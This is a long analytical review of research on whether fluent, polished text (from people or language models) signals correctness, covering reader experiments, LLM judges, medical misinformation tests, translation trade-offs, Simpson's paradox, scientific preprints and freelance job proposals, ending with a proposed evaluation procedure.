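The confidence interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value alone. A p-value of 0.43 corresponds to about 0.79 standard errors. The difference was 0.50 points, so one standard error is about 0.63 points, and the 95% confidence interval for true minus false runs from about −1.7 to +0.7. The result is compatible with readers rating false text as much as 1.7 points higher than true text, or as much as 0.7 points lower.

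The reported effect size (d = −0.21) implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the confidence interval corresponds to an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.59 for telling true text from false. To show that readers have no useful ability to do this, the researchers would have needed to choose in advance the smallest difference that matters, say one point, and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. With this standard error, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more.

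The design also confounds topic with truth. Among the unlabelled summaries, all the false ones were about silk or matcha, and all the true ones were about quantum computing. If readers are more doubtful of summaries about quantum computing, that would hide an ability to recognise the true ones.

The results for the banner suggest that this may have happened. There the topics were the other way round, with true summaries about silk and matcha and false ones about quantum computing, and readers rated the true ones 1.66 points higher (6.70 against 5.04). Suppose that the banner made no difference to how well readers recognised the truth. Let V be the number of points that truth adds to a rating and T the number that silk or matcha adds compared with quantum computing. Then

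V − T = −0.50 and V + T = 1.66

which gives V = 0.58 and T = 1.08. On this reading, people slightly preferred true text in both conditions, but the choice of topics masked the preference in one and exaggerated it in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the banner instead. The design can't settle the matter, and the paper itself recommends a new study that combines every topic with every condition.

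The experiment also had no clumsy summaries, so it can't show that fluency made people more trusting. Some participants mentioned fluency, though, and one wrote that the texts "sound believable and well written". The experiment can't show whether fluent text is more often right either, because the researchers decided how many summaries would be false.

The verification panel had by far the largest effect, with average ratings of 8.08 for true summaries and 3.93 for false ones. But the researchers had set the panel to be correct every time. When they calculated a real score like this for 200 answers by GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC for detecting false answers was only 0.535. People who trust such a panel in practice could therefore be relying on a cue little better than chance.

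In the *JudgeGPT* project, 154 people made 918 ratings of news fragments. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that participants rated GPT-4's text as more human than text from six other models. The researchers propose that fluency explains this, but they didn't measure fluency, and text can seem human without seeming true.

### What models know and what readers pick up

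Readers have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a model's own probabilities are a much better guide. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both on the same answers. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence.

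The study had 301 participants, each of whom judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the explanations that the models normally gave:

| Model and questions | Accuracy of the model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

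The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were less accurate than they would be on an ordinary set of questions. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

The readers' figures of about 0.59 to 0.60 lie at the upper end of the interval calculated from the 81-person experiment, so that experiment was too small to rule out the ability that Steyvers and colleagues found.

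The readers' figures could be slightly too low, because the paper's formula counts ties as zero. People often repeat round numbers, which produces ties, and if one pair in ten were tied, the correct figure would be 0.05 higher. This may just be a slip in the notation, and correcting it wouldn't close the gap between the readers and the models.

In the second experiment, another 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed confidence. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made readers more confident that the answer was right, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

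In this case there is some positive evidence that length didn't help. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.23, which means the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference to readers' ability as if it did. A p-value of 0.43 can't provide this kind of evidence.

The confidence wording also strongly affected readers' trust. They trusted an answer most when the explanation began with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". Each question was shown with all three openings to different participants, so the effect came from the wording and not from the difficulty of the question.

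This suggests making the wording match the model's probabilities. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the two already matched. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer was of limited use to them. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

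Fluency, length and confident wording are different properties, and each can make an answer persuasive without making it right. A reader's AUROC also reflects everything in the text and whatever the reader already knows, so it doesn't show whether the smoother explanations tended to accompany the right answers.

### Scoring fluency and facts separately

To test whether fluent text tends to be correct, someone has to judge both qualities in the same text. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, a collection of more than 7,000 answers to questions about award-winning papers in language technology. Sixteen openly available models produced the answers, in nine languages. For each answer, a native speaker with training in the field recorded whether it contained factual errors and whether its language was well formed, slightly flawed or poor.

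The pattern differed by language:

- In English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, the main problem was factual errors.
- In Gujarati and Telugu, it was poor language.
- In Italian, most answers were both fluent and correct.
- In Malayalam, the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four combinations of fluent or not and correct or not.

The paper charts these combinations without giving counts or a measure of association, so it doesn't give a fluency validity for any language. For Malayalam, fluency validity would be roughly 0.5 if a quarter of the answers fell into each combination, since half of the fluent answers and half of the others would then be right. In English, errors were evidently common among fluent answers, but this alone doesn't show whether they were even more common among the few clumsy ones.

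Pooling the languages wouldn't solve the problem, because it could create a link between fluency and correctness that exists in none of them, as pooling easy and hard questions can. Suppose that in one language 90% of answers are fluent and 80% are right, that in another 20% are fluent and 30% are right, and that neither language has such a link. With 100 answers from each, fluency validity is 0.5 in each language but 0.82 in the pooled set.

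The theory predicted a validity near 0.5 for text fluency only if a model writes equally well everywhere. These models often wrote badly in Gujarati and Telugu, so the quality of their prose could give some indication of correctness, though *CAP* doesn't establish whether it does. Most of the models were small, and the writing quality of the best current models probably varies less.

Sinha and colleagues define a "hallucination" as an answer that is fluent but false. Every hallucination is fluent by definition, so a count of hallucinations is not evidence that fluent answers tend to be wrong.

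Hallucinations made up 76% of the recorded cases for questions about quantities, 71% for questions that ask for a missing detail, and 35% for yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck, which may explain part of the difference.

A paper's citation count made no significant difference in any language. If citations reflect how often a paper appears in training text, this seems to conflict with the idea that models are most accurate about famous things. But all the papers had won awards, so their citation counts covered a restricted range, and citations may be a poor measure of how often a particular detail appears in training text.

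### AI judges that see the reasoning

Many evaluators now use a language model to mark answers, as did some of the studies of token probability. This can distort measured fluency validity. Suppose an evaluator has 50 fluent answers and 50 clumsy ones, and half of each group are right. True fluency validity is 0.5. If the model passes every right answer, 40% of the fluent wrong answers and none of the clumsy wrong ones, the evaluator will calculate a validity of 0.70.

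Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how easily a model's reasoning sways judges. A model answered 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right.

The most striking results are for factual questions that DeepSeek-V3.1 had answered, with 46.4% of its answers right. These are the shares of its wrong and right answers that four of the judges accepted, calculated from the published rates:

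| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 92% | 78% |

The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is ½(1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted). Reading the reasoning lowered it from 0.88 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, removing nearly all of the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

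Reasoning from a weaker model had a different effect on strong judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, but the share of right answers it accepted also fell, from 91% to 56%. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but only because 77% of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base rate instead favors a judge that accepts answers, because 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the same model judged those answers with the reasoning visible, it accepted 99% of them, and its accuracy was 95%, up from 75% without it. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 94%.

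Reasoning contains evidence as well as smooth prose, so these comparisons don't isolate fluency. Tu and colleagues therefore inserted four true but unrelated statements of common knowledge, such as that adults have 206 bones, into the reasoning for one factual set. Inserting them at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, but hardly changed Llama-3-8B's. Inserting them at the end usually had less effect.

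Tu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of fluency. But each inserted sentence was well written, and the insertions made the reasoning as a whole less relevant and coherent. A judge could reasonably distrust reasoning about a pop song if the reasoning opened with the boiling point of water. A better test of fluency would keep every step of the reasoning and only make the wording more awkward.

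The acceptance rates for the altered reasoning aren't split into right and wrong answers, but they still limit how well the judges could have done. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right. Even if every answer GPT-4o accepted was right, it rejected at least 59% of the right answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the minimum is 98%. The disruption therefore made these judges reject correct answers.

The researchers also replaced some of the true statements with false ones, such as a year of 100 days. This generally lowered acceptance further, but acceptance did not always fall as the number of errors rose. GPT-4o's rate dropped to 7.8% and then rose to 23.4% in the version labelled as entirely wrong. As printed, that version still correctly describes the Pacific as the largest ocean.

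All the judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning of their own. Newer models that check an answer before judging it may be harder to mislead.

### False claims in clinical prose

Medicine has a recognisable professional style, and false claims can be written in it. A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, tested whether language models accept such claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts, but the trade-press summary *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* and other accounts of the published paper report 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

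The false claims came from three sources:

- real hospital discharge notes, into each of which physicians had inserted one invented recommendation
- 140 pieces of health misinformation from social media
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

The basic prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information. Overall, the models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases. They accepted it in close to half of cases for discharge notes, and much less often for the other two sources. One note included invented advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted it.

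Mount Sinai quotes Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, as concluding that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (Reuters, 2026) similarly attributes the errors to a source that appears authoritative. This may be right, but the three sets of claims differed in more than style. The social-media claims included putting garlic in the rectum, which a model may reject because the myth and its refutation appear many times in its training data. The advice to drink cold milk is milder, and it was a single sentence in a long, otherwise genuine discharge note. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need to write the same false claim both as a discharge note and as a social-media post.

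In another comparison, the researchers held the claim constant and repeated each case with wording based on ten kinds of faulty argument. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth, while an appeal to authority increased it. Perhaps models have learned that "everyone says so" often accompanies misinformation, much as people in the training experiments learned to distrust easily legible statements. The two appeals can be equally fluent, so what a phrase suggests about its source can apparently matter more than how smoothly it reads.

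Larger models usually accepted fewer of the false claims. On average, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of them, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o was the hardest to mislead. A journal comment, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *Large language models and misinformation*, adds that models trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones.

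An evaluator needs to know how often a model accepts true claims as well as false ones. Every case contained a fabrication, so a model that rejected all medical advice would have had a perfect score. One model appeared highly resistant because it refused to answer in the required format. Discharge notes without errors would have shown whether the models could tell sound advice from false advice or tended to reject both.

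In addition, Omar's study tested only language models, not patients or doctors. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a scholarly viewpoint, argues that people who read a false claim in medical language judge the language instead of the content, and cites the study as evidence. That hypothesis is plausible, but the study didn't test it. As the journal comment points out, it also didn't investigate how much users trust these models.

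## Text in use: translation, scientific papers and job applications

In the experiments on readers, the researchers decided how many texts would be false and how well each would read. Field data consist of texts that people produced for their own purposes, so they contain good and bad writing in its natural proportions, which is necessary for measuring validity in Brunswik's sense. AI writing tools also spread quickly after 2022, so researchers can compare the same archive or marketplace before and after polished prose became easy to produce.

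Nobody assigned the AI tools at random, so people who write with AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. Few fields record whether a text is true. Translation comes closest, because a bilingual rater can check a translation against its source. For scientific papers and job applications, researchers have to rely on publication, hiring or an employer's rating. These outcomes are proxies for quality and don't establish that a text is true, since journals publish false findings and an employer can hire someone who lied in the application.

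### Accuracy and fluency in translation

Accuracy, which specialists often call adequacy, is how well a translation preserves the meaning of its source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a rater can judge fluency from the translation alone, but has to consult the source to judge accuracy. Evaluators have scored the two separately since at least 1966, when an American project called ALPAC rated "intelligibility" and "fidelity".

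Specialists have long disagreed about how accuracy and fluency are related in translation. Some expect a trade-off, because a translator who keeps every detail of the source must sometimes write awkwardly. Others report that accuracy and fluency rise together so closely that raters can hardly tell them apart. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, show that both views can be right.

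They used human ratings in which each translation starts with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and loses five for a major error and one for most minor errors. These are three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book":

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
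| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The top version reads naturally, but *gab* means "gave" and is less exact than "issued". The bottom version has the exact verb, but in a tense used mostly in formal German writing. In all three pairs, the more fluent translation is less accurate, so fluency validity for this sentence is zero.

Lim and colleagues found that, among translations of the same sentence, fluency and accuracy were negatively correlated for most source sentences. This was true of both machine translations from an annual contest and translations by Russian-speaking learners. Across the whole contest corpus, however, the correlation was positive (0.39). Across the learners' corpus it was close to zero (−0.09), perhaps because well over half the sentences had full marks, which left little variation to measure.

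### Simpson's paradox

The misleading link that can arise from pooling answers in two languages is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the pool. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two domains. In domain A, 90% of its answers are right and 90% are fluent. In domain B, both figures are 30%. Within each domain, fluency and correctness are unrelated:

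| | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Clumsy, right | Clumsy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Domain B | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| Both | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Fluent and clumsy answers are equally likely to be right within each domain, at 90% in domain A and 30% in domain B. But in the pooled data, 90 of the 120 fluent answers are right (75%), compared with 30 of the 80 clumsy ones (37.5%). Fluency validity is 0.5 in each domain and 0.83 in the pooled data.

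Pooling the domains can also reverse the relationship. With the same totals, suppose that 80 of the 90 fluent answers in domain A are right, as are all ten clumsy ones. In domain B, 6 of the 30 fluent answers and 24 of the 70 clumsy ones are right. Fluent answers are then right less often than clumsy ones in each domain (89% against 100% in A, and 20% against 34% in B), but more often in the pool (72% against 42.5%).

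Someone who can't tell which domain an answer came from should use the pooled figure, which in the original example gives a fluent answer a 75% chance of being right. Once they know the domain, the answer's fluency shouldn't change their estimate.

A corpus of translations also mixes easy and hard sentences. Simple sentences tend to get translations that are both accurate and fluent, so accuracy and fluency tend to rise together across the corpus. But among translations of the same sentence, the correlation is usually negative, and this is the correlation that matters to someone choosing between them.

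### Where the trade-off comes from

Lim and colleagues derive the trade-off from Bayes' theorem. Let x be the source sentence and y a translation of it. Then

log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

For a source text x and its translation y, Bayes' rule gives p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x). The term p(x | y) measures accuracy, because it is low if the source can't be recovered from the translation. The term p(y) measures fluency, and p(x) is the same for every translation of x. A translator chooses among good translations, for which p(y | x) is about equally high, so a more accurate one has to be less fluent.

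Part of the trade-off therefore comes from leaving out the bad translations. Suppose 100 answers are spread evenly over the four combinations of fluent or clumsy and right or wrong, so that fluency and correctness are unrelated. If the 25 that are both clumsy and wrong are deleted, all the remaining clumsy answers are right, but only half the fluent ones are. An evaluator who tests a collection after its worst answers have been removed could wrongly conclude that the model has a reversed domain.

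The researchers also estimated the probabilities in the formula with a translation model. Again, the correlation was negative within most sentences and positive across each corpus (0.63 to 0.69). Sentence length may account for some of the positive correlation, since a long sentence has a low probability even if it is idiomatic. The strength of a sentence's trade-off in the model's probabilities had practically no correlation with its strength in the human ratings, so the probabilities can't replace the raters here.

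Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, prove a more general result about whole translation systems. They call a system perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its output from text originally written in the target language. A system that ignored the source and printed random newspaper sentences would be perfectly natural but useless. Let A(N) be the highest accuracy any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Raising N can rule out systems but cannot admit new ones, so A(N) either stays level or falls.

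A poor system can improve in both accuracy and naturalness, but one already close to the limit has to give up some accuracy to sound more natural. This would explain why accuracy and naturalness rise together among weak systems but diverge among the best. Flamich and colleagues give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural translation, "My teacher is nice", loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

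The proof doesn't establish how large the trade-off is, and many sentences have a translation that is both exact and natural. The proof also has limited bearing on factual questions, since a chatbot can give the correct year for the opening of the Suez Canal without writing any less smoothly.

### Later evidence on translation

In novels, the trade-off between fluency and accuracy looks very small. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) examined 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. They measured fluency with a program that distinguishes translated English from original English by its sequence of parts of speech, and accuracy with COMET-KIWI, a model that predicts translation quality without a reference translation. The correlation between the two was −0.04 overall, −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.02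 for longer ones.

Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which hid part of the relationship. Controlling for length with the standard formula changes the correlation from −0.04 to about −0.08, which is still tiny. The correlation was weaker, and often not significant, for TranslateGemma, the only large language model in the study.

Both measures are automatic. The one for fluency is questionable because the program was trained to recognize original English using novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may give modern sentence structure a low score. It rated 28% of the human translations as more like original English than like a translation, compared with 15% of TranslateGemma's.

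For languages with little training text, the more pressing problem is fluent output with the wrong meaning. *ELR-1000* (2025) tested translation from endangered Indic languages into English, and nearly every model scored higher for fluency than for adequacy. Google's Gemini translated a sentence about cooking star fruit and fish as one about bamboo shoot and fish, in faultless English. It got the fruit right when the prompt supplied context. The average scores alone don't show how well fluency indicates correctness.

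Fluent errors used to be rare. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) found that 434 of 43,911 translations from a 2016 contest (0.99%) were fluent but inadequate. It warned that the neural systems then coming into use were more prone to such errors. The two results aren't directly comparable because the languages and scoring differ.

The mix of systems in a test also affects which automatic metrics seem to work. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that metrics that lean toward accuracy have an advantage on the contest data researchers use to check translation metrics, because of the systems that happen to be included. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) proposes giving the systems different weights so that evaluators can choose the balance between accuracy and fluency.

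### Complex writing in scientific papers

Liang et al. (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate how much of the text in 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024 had been modified by AI. Their estimates reached 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether a paper's style still indicates its quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Authors rarely say whether they used AI, so the researchers inferred it. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words were similar enough to those of the rewrites.

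They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading-ease score:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. The researchers reversed the sign, so that a higher number means harder text. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

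AI-assisted papers were more complex on average in all three archives. Greater complexity made a paper more likely to have been published if it showed no signs of AI, but less likely if it was AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal with syllables per word, the share of participial clauses and promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

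Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished prose is no longer a useful sign of merit. But they measured long words and long sentences, which make a text harder to read, so their measure is close to the opposite of felt fluency. If ease of reading is the cue, their result means that easier papers were less likely to be published when written without AI and more likely when written with it. The study did not measure grammar or coherence, so it leaves open whether text fluency has lost its value as a sign of merit.

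Several other explanations could account for some of the reversal:

- The detector sees only abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily. Among the papers it flags, the most complex may simply be those in which AI wrote the most, and their authors may have taken less care with the research as well.
- Reviewers read the prose before they decide. If they recognise an AI style and dislike it, complex AI-assisted papers will fail more often even if the research is equally good. The result would then reflect how reviewers use the cue, and not how well it tracks merit.
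- Authors chose for themselves whether to use AI. The reversal held after the researchers controlled for field and month, but they state that they can't establish cause.

The data also end in mid-2024, before reasoning models were available. A stricter test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on the impression a paper makes, such as whether other laboratories can replicate its findings.

### Why cheap signals stop informing

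A sign of quality separates good from bad only as long as it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. Economists use this idea, which goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets, to explain why such a sign can lose its value.

Suppose that tailoring an application to a job raises a worker's expected earnings by $3. A skilled programmer quickly sees what the job involves and spends time worth $2 on the application, while an unskilled one would need time worth $5. Only the skilled programmer finds it worthwhile, so a tailored application is evidence of skill. If a writing tool reduces the time needed to ten cents' worth for both, both will tailor their applications, and the employer learns nothing from the tailoring. Tailoring distinguishes the two programmers only if they need different amounts of time. If both needed the same amount, both would tailor when that time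 was worth $2, and neither would when it was worth $4.

Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to polished prose. In the example of Simpson's paradox, let domain A stand for careful authors and domain B for careless ones, and suppose a writing tool raises the share of fluent answers in domain B from 30% to 90%. Of the 200 pooled answers, 180 are now fluent, and 108 of those (60%) are right. Of the 20 clumsy answers, 12 (also 60%) are right. Fluency validity drops from 0.83 to 0.5, though the authors are right as often as before.

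In this example, fluency indicated who the author was, but not which of a careful author's answers were right. The argument therefore applies to a mixture of authors, and less to a single chatbot, which can write a smooth false sentence as easily as a smooth true one.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) tested the argument on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and split the data at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023, the website added its own AI tool for writing proposals.

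The language model Llama 4 Maverick scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job description and understood the task. These counted double, but their scores dropped to zero if the worker had copied the text almost word for word from another application. The other four were more general, such as whether the English was clear.

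| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value to employers of one more standard deviation | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job, per point | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to care about proposals, because workers whose proposals were one standard deviation better were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

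Afterwards, the score no longer predicted the rating. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to +2.3 percentage points per standard deviation, which excludes the earlier figure. A narrower range of scores doesn't explain the change, since the scores varied more than before.

Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals scored higher when they took longer to write, and more time was also associated with better ratings. Proposals from the website's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could apparently no longer tell from the text how long a worker had spent.

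Tailoring mattered far more to employers than general quality. Before ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation on the five tailoring points was worth about $27, compared with about $7 for the four general points. Galdin and Silbert describe the smaller value as not significantly different from zero, but by their own standard errors it clearly is significant. Clear English was only one of the four general points, so the study didn't measure the value of fluent writing by itself. Tailoring, which had been evidence that the worker had thought about the job, lost its value after ChatGPT.

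Only workers who were hired have ratings, and a five-star rating records the employer's satisfaction. Among other changes in the same years, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and busier employers may have read each one less closely. That could explain why they paid less for a good proposal, but not why good proposals stopped predicting good work.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They fitted the model to the earlier data, so these figures estimate what would happen if the signal vanished, not what employers did after 2022.

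### How employers adapted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the launch of the website's tool, using 5.8 million applications. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job description. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so those without access served as a comparison group, though not a random one. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and the workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most.

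The link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer weakened by 52% after the launch. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they seem to have discounted tailored proposals in general, including those that workers had written themselves. But workers may have written some of the remaining proposals with ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe. The link weakened by about half among employers who had hired recently on the website and by just over a quarter among the others.

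Employers instead relied more on workers' past ratings. The link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, although they followed the market for only five months after the launch. A record of past jobs is harder to produce with a writing tool than a good proposal, but capable workers who have just joined don't have a record yet.

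## How an evaluator can test a domain and find where fluency fails

There is no standard test of whether fluency indicates correctness in a given domain. The procedure proposed below combines methods from the memory experiments, the benchmark tests and the studies of readers. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. Define the domain and draw questions from it as users ask them.
2. Fix the fluency measure, the prompt and the grading rules in advance.
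3. Have graders mark the answers without seeing the fluency scores.
4. Compute fluency validity or AUROC within the domain.
5. Set the smallest difference in fluency that counts, and report how many pairs remain.
6. Compare the result with the base rate and with simple rivals, such as question difficulty and answer length.
7. Calculate a confidence interval and reach one of four verdicts: valid, uninformative, reversed or undecided.

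The evaluator also needs to know how fluency will be used. If it will be used to choose between several answers to one question, the test should compare answers within each question. If it will be used to decide which questions to pass to a human expert, the test should compare answers to different questions, where fluency usually predicts correctness better.

### Drawing questions as users ask them

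Brunswik thought psychologists should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his 1944 study, in which an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily life over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. After 180 such moments, Brunswik could generalise to the objects she ordinarily saw.

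To test a chatbot, an evaluator can draw questions at random from the log of real questions, with personal details removed. A question that 500 people asked should have 500 chances of being drawn, and the evaluator should keep the spelling mistakes and vague wording.

Dhami and colleagues show how the choice of questions can make a good cue look bad. Among the 50 largest US cities, having one of the world's busiest airports points to the larger of two cities 60% of the time. It fails for Atlanta and Baltimore, because Atlanta has the busy airport but Baltimore had more inhabitants. Suppose a person relies on this cue alone and is 60% confident each time. On 100 random pairs where the cue applies, they will be right about 60 times, so their confidence is accurate. If an experimenter keeps all 40 pairs where the cue fails but only 20 where it works, the same person is right 33% of the time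 and looks badly overconfident.

This seems to have happened in much of the research on human overconfidence. In a 1991 study by Gigerenzer and two colleagues, people were on average 71% confident and 72% correct on randomly drawn pairs of German cities. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, they were 67% confident but 53% correct. Dhami and colleagues also cite a later review of 130 data sets, in which overconfidence was pronounced for selected questions and close to zero for representative ones, even after the reviewers controlled for difficulty.

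Many AI benchmarks are selected sets by design. The developers of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, tried to remove any question that existing models could answer, and they acknowledge that models' low scores are partly a result of this. Such a filter also affects measures of fluency. In this invented example, a new model answers 1,000 questions from users. The evaluator then removes most of the questions that an older model can answer, which are mainly those that the new model answers fluently and correctly:

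| | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Hesitant, right | Hesitant, wrong | Fluency validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users' questions | 640 | 80 | 160 | 120 | 0.86 |
| After the filter | 40 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 0.43 |

The filter has turned a valid domain into a reversed one, even though the model and its answers are the same. An evaluator who saw only the filtered set would warn users against the answers they should trust most.

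Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a question with a wrong key looks like one that models can't answer. If 20 of the 1,000 keys are wrong, they make up 2% of the original set but about 6% of the 320 questions that remain. *HLE-Verified* (2026) had to revise the question or the answer for some items in Humanity's Last Exam.

Cleaning up a benchmark can hide cases where fluency fails as a sign of correctness. An evaluator might delete every question on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, assuming the key is wrong. This removes some questions with wrong keys, but it also removes questions about popular misconceptions, where the models agree on a wrong answer. A person should check these questions before anyone deletes them.

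Calibration figures from filtered sets should be read with the same caution. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* points out that if confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, overconfidence grows. A set chosen for its difficulty will therefore tend to show a large calibration error. *Humanity's Last Exam* treats this error as a sign of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues object that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

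### Fixing the prompt and grading blind

Small changes in a prompt can change the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on grade-school mathematics problems, models were up to 19.5% more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's.

The wording of a prompt can affect ranking as well as calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated the chance that a change to a computer program would work. Prompting them to look for faults raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 for a Gemini model and from 0.55 to 0.64 for a Claude model. In one case, the estimated chance of success fell from 85% to 25% after the reviewing model identified another part of the program that would still omit a new field.

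An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best AUROC will overstate how well fluency predicts correctness. Trying several prompts on a pilot sample is fine, as long as the reported AUROC comes from new questions.

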